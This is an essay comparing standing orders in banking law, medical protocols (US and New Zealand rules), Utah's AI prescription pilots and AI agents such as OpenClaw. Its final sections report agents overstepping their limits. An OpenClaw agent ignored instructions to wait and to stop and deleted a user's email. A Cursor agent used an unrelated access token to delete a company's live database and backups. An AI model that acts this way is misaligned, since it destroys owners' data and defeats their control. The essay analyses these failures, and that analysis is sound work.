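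These were one-off payments, but the reasoning applies to standing orders too. A bank's *mandate* is the terms on which it agrees to carry out a customer's payment instructions. Unless the bank and customer have agreed otherwise, the bank's duty to follow the mandate is strict, and it is not the bank's job to judge whether a payment is wise. Its duty to use reasonable care applies only where the instruction leaves it something to decide, such as how to send the money.

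Sometimes the cancellation is unclear. In a 1920s case, a customer sent his bank a telegram to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked him what he meant. The House of Lords accepted that a bank must take care in such cases, but decided that this bank had done nothing wrong.

Mrs Philipp's lawyers relied on a line of cases about people who give instructions on someone else's behalf. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that a director is stealing from his company, it must make inquiries before paying out the company's money on his orders. Lord Leggatt explained that this is because the company may not have authorised the payment. Mrs Philipp gave the instructions herself. She had been deceived, but she intended Barclays to send the money, so her claim was against the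 fraudsters. Lord Leggatt did think it arguable that, once she reported the fraud, Barclays should have asked whether she wanted it to try to recover the money.

Barclays had a contractual right to refuse payments that it reasonably connected with fraud, but that right did not oblige it to refuse them. It blocked a third transfer, of £250,000, after a warning from the police, while the couple were still trying to persuade its staff to send the money. Similarly, the Payment Services Regulations now let a bank hold a payment while it makes inquiries, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer. The bank may hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order at the latest. It must tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless that would be unlawful.

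The court left open the possibility that a bank might have to hold back a payment if it knew something that the customer did not and that would clearly change her mind. An Australian judge had given the similar example of a carrier with orders to leave goods on a particular loading platform. If he arrived to find the factory on fire, nobody would expect him to unload. This limit could not help Mrs Philipp, who knew everything about the transfers that Barclays knew. It could matter more for a standing order, because the customer may have given the instruction years before the bank learns that something is wrong.

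Lord Leggatt thought Parliament and regulators should decide whether banks bear losses like hers. An Act passed about two weeks before the judgment provided for compulsory reimbursement of some victims, with the sending and receiving banks normally paying half each. The reimbursement covers only payments through the UK's Faster Payments system, so transfers to the Emirates would not have qualified.

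### Rent paid after a tenancy ends

Suppose the tenant's lease ends on 30 September 2026. She moves out and forgets about her standing order. The bank sends her old landlord £900 on 1 October and another £900 on Monday 2 November, because the 1st is a Sunday. She notices on 20 November and cancels the order before December's payment, but by then she has paid £1,800 for a flat she no longer rents.

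The bank owes her nothing, because both payments matched her instruction. She can ask the landlord for the money, since English law generally lets people recover what they paid by mistake. If he has disappeared or gone bankrupt, she bears the loss.

If she instead cancelled the order on 29 September and the bank paid anyway, both payments are unauthorised. If she first reports them on 20 November, and the bank did not already know about them, it must refund £1,800 by the end of Monday 23 November. It is then up to the bank to recover the money from the landlord.

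Suppose instead that a letting agency collected her rent by direct debit. She forgets to cancel, and the agency forgets to close her file, so it takes the same sums on the same days. She gets no warning, because the amount has not changed. If the agency accepts that the tenancy was over, its collections should count as errors under the Guarantee. According to Direct Debit, the bank must then refund all £1,800 immediately, even though the agency made the mistake. The bank can take the matter up with the agency, and the tenant keeps her refund even if the agency has gone out of business.

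The agency might instead argue that she gave notice too late and owed October's rent. The Guarantee cannot settle a dispute about her contract. If she got her £1,800 back but did owe for October, she would have to return £900.

The legal right to a refund of unexpectedly large payments would help her less. She would have to claim October's £900 by 26 November, and the bank could argue that the agency had always taken exactly £900. She could reply that nobody expects to pay rent on a flat after leaving it. Her argument seems better, but she would still have to win the dispute. If the agency had charged her card instead, she would have to rely on this argument.

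The tenant made the same mistake with the standing order as with the direct debit, but only the direct debit left someone else a decision to make. Once she had set up the standing order, the bank had nothing to decide, so it is liable only if it departs from her instruction. She bears the risk that her circumstances will change. With the direct debit, the letting agency chose to collect rent in October when it had every reason to know that the tenancy was over. The Direct Debit Guarantee requires her bank to refund her first because she can easily reach it, but the agency is responsible for the mistaken collection.

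The standing-order customer knew when her tenancy ended and the bank did not, so there is a case for leaving the loss with her, though this can seem harsh when banks already check payments for signs of fraud. A bank that had to guess whether a tenancy had ended would need to ask customers about their private lives, and it would sometimes hold back rent that was due. It would also face greater liability, because a bank that may judge whether to pay has to judge with reasonable care. The tenant could avoid most of the risk by setting a final payment date when she signs the lease. The case for leaving the risk with her is much weaker if she can no longer notice that anything has changed.

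### Death and loss of capacity

A customer who develops dementia may go on paying for a gym she can't remember joining. Lord Leggatt said that a bank with reasonable grounds to believe that a customer can no longer manage her money may have to make inquiries before following her instructions. A cashier might notice that a customer at the counter is confused, but the bank has no reason to speak to her when it pays a standing order from 2019, so it sees no such sign.

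When a customer dies, her contract with the bank ends automatically. Once someone notifies the bank, it must freeze accounts in her sole name and cancel all standing orders and direct debits, according to the British Bankers' Association leaflet *Bereaved customers* (2020). At Lloyds Bank, a surviving joint holder can keep using a joint account.

Payments made after the death but before the bank hears of it are harder to classify. In a complaint against TSB (DRN 6020414), the Financial Ombudsman Service reasoned that a customer's authorisation of his direct debits ceased when he died, because he could no longer consent. Taken literally, this reasoning would make every later payment unauthorised, including those made before the bank could have known of the death. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme treats an account as operating normally until the bank has actual notice of the death. This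 approach is fairer to a bank that has only followed its instructions, and it gives relatives a reason to report a death quickly.

Once the bank has been told of the death, it has much less excuse. The customer's widow contacted TSB on 19 September 2023, but TSB did not block his account until 27 October. The ombudsman was not persuaded that TSB had needed to see a death certificate first.

A company's standing orders and direct debits can continue after the person who set them up dies, because the bank's customer is the company, which still exists. If that person was the sole director and the only one who could give the bank instructions, HSBC will make no new payments from the account but will continue the existing standing orders and direct debits. Until the company appoints someone else, nobody there has the authority to tell the bank to stop them.

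## Medical standing orders

A nurse carrying out a medical standing order has to examine the patient first, whereas a bank carrying out a standing order only has to check the date and the balance.

Normally a doctor sees a patient and prescribes a drug, and a nurse then gives it. With a standing order, the doctor has decided months beforehand which drug to give, at what dose, and when to withhold it. When someone arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, a nurse under such an order can ask about allergies and recent bleeding and then give aspirin before a doctor is free.

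The nurse decides only whether the patient fits the standing order. She is not prescribing, which the law reserves for doctors and a few other professions. Someone needs to check both the order and how nurses use it, and the United States and New Zealand give that job to different people.

### The US hospital rule

American hospitals must meet federal conditions to be paid by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. One condition, 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3), covers standing orders. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, added it in a 2012 package meant to cut paperwork. In *Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2012), CMS estimated that letting hospitals use standing orders would save them $90 million a year.

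A hospital may use a standing order only if:

1. The medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy have reviewed and approved it.
2. It is consistent with nationally recognised guidelines based on evidence.
3. The same people review it regularly to check that it is still useful and safe.
4. The practitioner who ordered the treatment, or another who is responsible for the patient's care, promptly dates, times and authenticates the order in the patient's record.

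Authenticating an order means signing it, usually on a computer. The doctor who signs may not have helped write the protocol or known that the nurse was using it. The order really comes from the hospital, acting through three groups of staff, so it doesn't lapse when one doctor resigns.

Authentication, the doctor's signature after the drug is given, usually does not ratify the nurse's decision. If the patient met the protocol's criteria, the nurse already had authority to give the drug, and if not, signing cannot undo the dose. The signature is useful mainly because it makes a doctor find out what the patient has had, while there may still be time to treat a bad reaction. Most of that benefit is lost when a doctor signs forty orders at the end of a shift without reading them properly.

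### Must an order name a patient?

Many hospitals have electronic lists from which a doctor admitting someone with pneumonia selects antibiotics, tests and fluids. CMS's guidance for hospital inspectors distinguishes these menus from standing orders by who can start the treatment. The four conditions do not apply if the doctor must select each item before anyone can act on it. They all apply if a nurse may start treatment when a patient meets set criteria, whatever the hospital calls the document.

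Hospitals and regulators spent much of the 2000s arguing over whether nurses should be able to start treatment without a doctor's order for the particular patient. The older view was that every drug order had to be for a particular patient and come from someone responsible for that patient's care. Vaccines were the first exception. In 2000 the federal government's vaccine advisers recommended standing orders for adult vaccination, and in 2002 CMS stopped requiring an individual doctor's order for influenza and pneumococcal vaccines. Hospital nurses can still give these two vaccines under a physician-approved policy after checking for contraindications, and no doctor has to sign afterwards.

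CMS was stricter about other drugs. Its early 2008 guidance required an order from the patient's own practitioner before anyone started a protocol, even one approved by the medical staff. The nurse with the aspirin would have had to find a doctor first, which the protocol was meant to avoid. Hospitals and emergency doctors objected, and in October 2008 CMS changed its position. A practitioner still had to sign an order in the patient's record, but the timing of the signature was not to delay emergency or other necessary care. The 2012 rule added this arrangement to the regulations.

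The stricter view was reasonable for doctors who knew the patient. A protocol is written for typical patients, and a doctor who knows that a patient had a stomach bleed last year may spot a danger that the protocol's author never considered. But a doctor who has not yet met the patient knows no more than the nurse, and often less, so requiring the doctor's approval first delays the drug without adding any information. Under the compromise, each patient still has their own order, but a nurse creates it at the bedside and a doctor confirms it later.

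### New Zealand's regulations

New Zealand makes one named person, the issuer, responsible for a standing order. The government's *Medicines (Standing Order) Regulations 2002*, amended in 2011 and 2016, require the issuer to be a doctor, dentist, nurse practitioner or optometrist. The people who act on the order must work in health care and are typically nurses or paramedics without prescribing rights.

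The order must be in writing, and the issuer must sign and date it. It has to state:

- why it is necessary, and the circumstances in which it applies
- which kinds of staff may use it, and the skills and training they need
- which patients it covers, and for which treatments
- each medicine, with the reasons for giving it, the dose, the method and the reasons not to give it
- what the staff must write down
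- whether the issuer must countersign each use, and how soon
- how long it lasts, or that it lasts until the issuer replaces or cancels it

A template in the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Standing Order Guidelines* (2016) uses a standing order for urinary infections as an example. The order might cover females over 12 who have typical symptoms, a positive urine test and no complicating factors, and exclude anyone who is pregnant, breastfeeding or allergic to the drug. A nurse can apply nearly all of these criteria by asking questions and reading a test strip, but "no complicating factors" calls for more clinical judgment.

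Until August 2011 the issuer had to countersign every single use. Issuers can now decide whether to countersign, so a doctor might check everything a new nurse does and less of what an experienced one does. An issuer who countersigns less than once a month, or not at all, must instead audit a sample of the records every month. The guidelines set minimum sizes for the sample:

| Uses of the order | Minimum share to check |
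|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 50% |
| 21 to 100 | 20–30% |
| More than 100 | 15–20% |

The New Zealand Ministry of Health recommends doubling the sample if any record in it departs from the order. An issuer with several standing orders has to sample the records for each one separately, so that good orders don't obscure problems with a badly written one.

At least once a year, the issuer must also consider whether the order is still necessary and whether its terms are still right. The tenant's bank had no such duty to notice change. The issuer is supposed to find out if, for example, local bacteria have become resistant to the antibiotic in the order and patients are staying ill even though the nurse follows it perfectly.

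Many of these duties belong only to the person who signed the order. The ministry therefore advises that a clinic needs a new standing order if the issuer leaves or takes extended leave. The regulations don't cancel the old order automatically, and the guidelines don't define "extended", but an issuer who has to audit records every month can hardly be away much longer than a month. HSBC, by contrast, keeps paying a company's standing orders after its only director dies. The bank's approach has some merit because stopping the payments could put the company out of business, but it is harder to defend for a drug when nobody is checking how staff use it.

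An issuer, health provider or employing practitioner who breaks the regulations without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to NZ$500. The fine is trivial for a doctor, and professional discipline is a much greater threat.

### How the duties divide

| | Issuer | Executor |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Chooses the drug, dose and exclusions; decides what training staff need | Learns the order and completes the training |
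| With the patient | Usually absent | Checks that the order fits the patient; decides whether to use it; gives the drug correctly |
| Afterwards | Countersigns or audits; makes sure someone looks into adverse incidents | Records the assessment, the treatment and any reaction |
| Every year | Reviews the order and, where it sets skill requirements, the staff's skills | |

The division makes it fairly easy to trace a mistake. Suppose a pregnant woman receives an antibiotic that could harm the baby. If the order excluded pregnant patients and the nurse never asked, the nurse made the mistake. If the order didn't mention pregnancy, the issuer made the mistake, though an experienced nurse might be expected to know better. If the nurse had skipped the question for six months and the monthly audits should have revealed it, both the nurse and the issuer are at fault.

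Unlike the other arrangements so far, a standing order in New Zealand can permit a nurse to give a medicine but can't require it. A bank must pay when the customer's instruction is valid, and an American commander has an obligation as well as a right to defend the unit. A nurse who feels that something is wrong can withhold the medicine and call a doctor, even if the patient meets every criterion in the order. The decision can therefore draw on what she notices as well as what the order's author foresaw. This works less well if her employer measures her by how many patients she sees.

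### What hospitals may never order in advance

Another Medicare condition, 42 CFR 482.13(e)(6), bans standing orders and "as needed" orders for restraint and seclusion. Restraint means holding or strapping a patient so that she can't move freely, or controlling her behaviour with a drug that isn't a standard treatment for her condition. Seclusion means confining her alone in a room that she can't leave. A doctor may write "paracetamol as needed" but not "wrist straps as needed". If staff release a patient and she becomes violent again an hour later, they need a new order to restrain her again.

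In an emergency, staff may restrain a patient first and get the order during the restraint or immediately afterwards. If the restraint is for violent or self-destructive behaviour, each order for an adult lasts at most four hours, and a doctor or another trained clinician must see the patient in person within the first hour.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) introduced rules of this kind in 1999, the year after the *Hartford Courant*, a Connecticut newspaper, documented 142 deaths connected with restraint or seclusion over a decade. The 2012 reforms relaxed one part of the rules, so if a patient dies while only in soft wrist restraints, the hospital now records the death in a log instead of reporting it. CMS can demand immediate access to the log.

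It is not obvious why restraint is excluded but giving a powerful drug isn't. Danger can't be the whole explanation, because New Zealand allows standing orders for warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, and the ministry merely suggests extra checks on the nurse's competence. Reversibility doesn't explain it either, since a nurse can unfasten a strap in seconds but can't remove a drug from the blood.

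Consent explains more of the difference. A patient can normally refuse an aspirin, whereas staff restrain a patient without her agreement. Once restrained, she can't easily leave, complain or call for help, so one of the usual checks on a mistaken order is missing.

Restraint can also benefit the staff. Two nurses working at night can run a ward more easily if the most difficult patient is strapped to the bed, and federal rules forbid restraint for the convenience of staff. An order to restrain a patient "if agitated" would leave a nurse a lot of room to use restraint for her own convenience, because no definition of agitation is precise enough to determine in advance which cases qualify.

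None of these features alone would be enough to require a fresh decision each time, since many standing orders involve some judgment and nurses give some drugs to unconscious patients who can't consent. Together, they make a strong case for requiring one. CMS's guidance fits this explanation reasonably well, since it allows as-needed restraint for a patient whose condition makes her injure herself repeatedly. Her need is lasting and predictable, and the restraint is plainly meant to protect her.

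### Do standing orders help patients?

The best-known test of standing orders is a randomised trial by Dexter and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2004. It covered 3,777 patients on six general wards of an American public teaching hospital over 14 months in 1998 and 1999. The hospital's computer identified patients due for influenza or pneumococcal vaccines. For one group, it sent vaccine orders straight to the nurses when patients were about to go home, while for the other it showed the doctor a reminder with the order ready to accept.

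| Eligible patients who received the vaccine | Standing order | Reminder to doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 42% | 30% |
| Pneumococcal | 51% | 31% |

In both groups, the computer found the eligible patients and prepared the order. The main difference was whether a doctor had to approve it. Where approval was required, there was about one fewer influenza vaccination for every eight eligible patients, and one fewer pneumococcal vaccination for every five. The timing also differed, so part of the gap may be due to asking at discharge. Even with standing orders, more than half of the patients who were due for an influenza vaccine didn't get one.

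Vaccination is a nearly ideal case for standing orders because the eligibility rules are simple and the risk is small. Reviews of harder tasks have also been favourable. In a 2014 Cochrane review, Blackwood and colleagues combined 17 trials with 2,434 patients on breathing machines. The trials compared usual practice with a written protocol that staff followed to reduce the machine's support. The protocols cut the average time on the machine by 26%, with no clear effect on deaths. The trials varied a good deal, and the benefit presumably depends on how quickly a hospital's doctors act without a protocol.

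The same year, Shaw and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, with 23,004 patients in total, in which nurses followed protocols to adjust drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. Patients' systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) fell by 3.7 points more than under usual care, and a standard measure of long-term blood sugar fell by 0.4 percentage points more. The improvements were modest, and many of the studies described their protocols too briefly for another clinic to copy.

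There is much less evidence about errors. A trial that counts vaccinations or blood pressure readings can miss the occasional patient who should never have received the drug. A wrong dose in a standing order can also harm everyone who gets the drug until somebody notices, whereas a doctor who misjudges a dose at the bedside harms one patient. The requirement that pharmacists and nurses approve the order before it is used is therefore probably a better safeguard than any signature afterwards.

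### AI prescription renewal in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system would renew prescriptions for its residents. The system comes from Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a network of doctors who see patients by video. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily suspend state rules for one company to gather evidence. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

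A patient who has run out of refills proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system compares the photograph with a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks about her condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests, and applies clinical guidelines. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers her to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

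The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug such as an opioid. The original list had 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the company left out all injections. The list includes apixaban, a blood thinner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the office has since removed butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The office says it is generally less willing to test an AI where a mistake would do more harm and be harder to undo. It also says that no exclusion is permanent, so these limits are weaker than the ban on standing orders for restraint.

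A doctor who prescribes a drug also chooses how many refills to allow, and when they run out, the patient has to return to someone who can see whether she has changed. Automating renewals can remove this check, even though they may seem like the safest prescriptions to automate because a doctor has already chosen the drug. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in adult medicine, similarly told Utah's medical board that a refill request can be a chance to catch a worsening condition. The AI asks about new symptoms but relies on the patient to report them, and it can't see that she has lost weight or is short of breath. The pilot keeps a weaker form of the check by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before she must see a clinician.

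In September 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, started a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for mild acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that it looks at photographs of the face and can choose only from treatments approved beforehand, all of them applied to the skin. Both pilots begin with a doctor approving every prescription and then reduce the checking in stages:

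| Phase | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each one before the pharmacy gets it; originally the first 250 patients | A doctor approves each one; 100 patients |
| 2 | A doctor reviews each one afterwards; next 1,000 patients | A doctor reviews them afterwards, every day; 500 patients |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

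The office later tightened the first phase for Doctronic, which must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance. This prevents a good record with blood pressure pills from releasing antidepressants. (Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires all of them.)

The third phase involves less human checking than New Zealand recommends for a trained nurse. Suppose four of 400 renewals in a month are mistakes. A 5% sample has about a one in five chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about one in three. New Zealand's 15–20% would give roughly an even chance. Doctronic also has another AI model check every conversation, which should help unless both models miss the same mistakes. Finding one mistake in software can also lead engineers to many others like it. That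 is a good reason to check more closely at the start, since the same fault could otherwise affect every patient with the same combination of drugs.

### Who answers for an AI's renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy emphasises that every prescription carries the name and licence of a human doctor, who is accountable for it. The companies must have malpractice cover for the AI or insure themselves, and may not use their terms of service to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Patients keep all their usual rights to sue. Doctronic has promised to cover any claims against the state offices arising from the pilot.

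Under the signed agreement, the state's licensing division will not take action for unprofessional conduct against the named doctor for relying on the AI, if he only lends his name to the renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A patient could still sue him, but he would be at little risk of losing his licence. This is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it also means that a patient can infer less than usual from his name on the prescription, because nobody may have used any medical judgment about her. In New Zealand, the issuer of a standing order has to audit, review and sign, and is accountable for doing so, whereas the Utah agreement gives similar duties to the company.

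If a patient sued, it is uncertain who would pay. Doctors are normally responsible for what they sign. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

### The pilot so far

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April calling on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. The state refused a day later because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good answer for the first phase but did little to address the board's concern about the later ones. The office and the board have since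 set up a joint working group.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's health record from her in-person provider. The contract changes it has listed since then don't include such a requirement.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was right in 69% of cases and too cautious in the rest. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about two that neither doctor accepted, and declined about nine that doctors thought it could have renewed.

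The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the approvals that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The 91% figure is more useful, but it needs a comparison, since two doctors reading the same file don't always agree either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish how often doctors disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. As the American College of Physicians argued, agreement alone doesn't establish safety. A doctor who reads only what the AI collected will miss anything it failed to ask about.

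The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes the pilot's results after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the company rated the system's disagreements with doctors as moderate risk at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

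One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. That caution no doubt sent some people to a doctor unnecessarily. But loosening an escalation rule is a decision for the issuer, and here the change is proposed by Doctronic, which built the system and would like to handle more renewals. The office's policy is that a company should gain nothing by escalating less. To enforce that policy, the office would need to approve such adjustments itself and check the newly approved cases separately.

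About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the AI had not yet renewed any prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The pilot's original 12-month term ended in October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that continuing it would require a new decision. By then, the office had also authorised two other companies to run refill pilots.

Utah can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Federal law may also reserve prescribing for humans. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene in the refill programme. This signal is less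 secure than a waiver because the agency could change its mind while patients were relying on the service.

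## AI agents that run on standing orders

A state office negotiated the terms on which Doctronic's system could renew prescriptions, and doctors checked its first decisions. By contrast, the owner of a general-purpose AI agent can write it a standing order in ten minutes without needing anyone else's approval.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct by text message. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* explains how an owner can give the agent "permanent operating authority" over a recurring job, such as sorting email. For each job, the owner writes down the scope, the triggers, the escalation rules and the *approval gates*, which are acts the agent may not take without a person's sign-off.

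The owner saves all this in a text file, AGENTS.md, in the agent's working folder. A language model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw inserts this file at the start of each one. OpenClaw inserts only a few files with set names, so the agent may never see an order that its owner saved in a subfolder and mentioned nowhere else.

In OpenClaw, a separate scheduler wakes the agent. In the documentation's example, this happens at 8 a.m. New York time, Monday to Friday, with a short message telling the agent to sort the inbox "per standing orders". *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists similar scheduling and background features in two well-known coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

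### The Friday report, line by line

The documentation's first full example is a weekly status report. The right-hand column below assumes that the owner has added no other limits.

| Line of the standing order | What it leaves to judgment | What holds the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: compile the data, write the report, deliver it to stakeholders | Who counts as a stakeholder | The model following the text |
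| Trigger: every Friday at 4 p.m. | Nothing | The scheduler |
| Approval gate: none for standard reports, but flag anomalies for a person | What counts as standard | The model following the text |
| Escalation: if a data source is unavailable, or a figure is more than two standard deviations from normal | What "normal" is | The model following the text |
| Steps: collect the figures, compare them with last week and the targets, write the file, send a summary, log it | What to put in the summary | The model following the text |
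| Do not send reports to external parties | Whether a contractor is external | The model following the text |
| Do not change the source data | Very little | The model following the text |
| Do not skip delivery because the figures look bad | The difference between bad and unusual | The model following the text |

OpenClaw warns that "standing orders without triggers become suggestions". The same is true of limits that no software enforces.

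The escalation rule is less precise than it looks, because the steps call for a comparison with last week and with the targets, which isn't enough to calculate a standard deviation. Even with a longer history, a normally distributed figure will fall outside two standard deviations about one week in twenty. A report with ten independent figures would have at least one outlier in more than a third of weeks, so the owner, like Commander Benson on the *Fitzgerald*, could end up with a rule that requires too many calls.

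The escalation rule also conflicts with the last line of the order. If sales halve one week, the agent should stop and ask under the rule, but deliver the report anyway under the last line. An employee would probably call the boss. The model has to choose one reading, and the owner may not learn which until Friday evening.

None of the lines gives an end date or requires a yearly review, as New Zealand does for medical standing orders. OpenClaw only advises owners to read the agent's logs weekly and update the orders as their needs change. It also advises them to start with narrow authority and widen it as trust grows. This advice is sound, but one of OpenClaw's examples shows how loosely people may apply it. An agent drafts social media posts, and the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days. After that the agent has "standing approval", regardless of how many of its posts the owner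 had to correct.

### What the software enforces

The scheduler runs outside the model, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, so a job starts on time whatever the model does. By default, the scheduler also ends an *isolated* run, one that begins with a fresh conversation, after 60 minutes. If the owner presses Stop or removes the job, the run ends at once, while an ordinary change of settings takes effect at the next run. OpenClaw has thus settled in advance what happens when the owner revokes a job while the agent is working, although it can't undo what the agent has already done. If a restart interrupts a run, the scheduler may try the job again and prompt the agent to work out how far it had got, but OpenClaw doesn't guarantee that each act happens only once, so the agent could send the same email twice.

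Owners can restrict which tools a job may use. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* explains that a job the agent sets up can use only tools the agent had at the time. If an owner sets up a job without listing any tools, the job may use all of them.

Owners can also require the agent to get approval before it runs a command on their computer. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, this requirement is off by default when the agent works directly on the owner's machine. Once the owner turns it on, the software refuses a scheduled command that needs approval if no device is connected to receive the request. To avoid approving the same command repeatedly, the owner can choose "Always allow", which creates a *standing grant* for that exact command in that job. If the command changes by a single character, or the owner edits the job, the agent has to ask again. This makes a standing grant nearly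 as narrow as an instruction to send £900 to a landlord, while the text file is closer to general delegation.

At the start of an isolated run, OpenClaw tells the model that no one is present to clarify or approve anything and that its final reply should be finished work, not a question. The job's own instructions override this if they deliberately call for a question. An owner who wants the agent to stop and ask should therefore say so in the message that starts the run, as the inbox example does with "Escalate unknowns". The agent can then send its question and leave the matter until morning, but it can't get an immediate answer as a ship's officer can by calling the captain.

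The best safeguard may be the way OpenClaw is meant to start most scheduled jobs. When someone has asked for the same task several times, the agent offers to schedule it and restates the job in a plain sentence for the owner to confirm. It then runs the job once while the owner is there to see the result. By then, the owner has read several examples of what she is authorising.

### Summer Yue's inbox

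In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email without permission from its user, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Willison (2026), a programmer, copied her posts to his blog and described her screenshot of the conversation.

Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Her real inbox was far bigger and triggered *compaction*. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, the software replaces the older messages with a summary, as OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains. Yue concluded that compaction had removed her instruction to wait.

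At 6 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while Goldman reported that the agent deleted the whole inbox.

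Yue's instruction was very clear. If she is right about compaction, the agent lost it because it existed only as a chat message. OpenClaw advises owners to put everything in AGENTS.md and not to assume that the agent will remember what they said. An instruction in that file would have been more likely to survive, though the model would still have had to follow it.

Her diagnosis is plausible but unproved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when she asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". The reply seems to contradict her explanation, but her question had just repeated the instruction, and a model will readily apologise for whatever its user describes.

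The weeks of testing were little help, because the small test inbox never filled the model's working memory and so never triggered compaction. The agent's success in those tests was evidence that it judged emails well, but almost no evidence of what would happen after compaction.

The stop control failed too. About two days after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that treats "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" as commands to halt. Earlier versions presumably passed those messages to the model as ordinary conversation. Users shouldn't need to remember the right wording in an emergency, but the phrase must still be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything", which Yue typed at 6:02, might not work even now.

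The agent also had credentials it did not need, since it could have made suggestions with read-only access to her email. With that limit, losing the instruction would have done no harm. Yue took the blame and called it a "rookie mistake". She was awake and watching, but if the agent had done the same thing overnight, it could have worked through all her old email before she woke.

### The PocketOS database

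Memory does not seem to have been the problem at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, wrote a little over 30 hours after the event.

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live customer database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a copy of its system for testing, when it came across login details that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. The deletion required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and the agent used one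 it found in a file unrelated to the task. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the database, so both were lost.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

The agent went beyond its task, which was in the test system and did not involve deleting anything. It could delete live data because the token it used allowed it. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and he writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete live data. The case is a concrete example of Bucci and Lu's distinction between capability and authority, since the agent had the capability to delete the company's entire records but not the authority.

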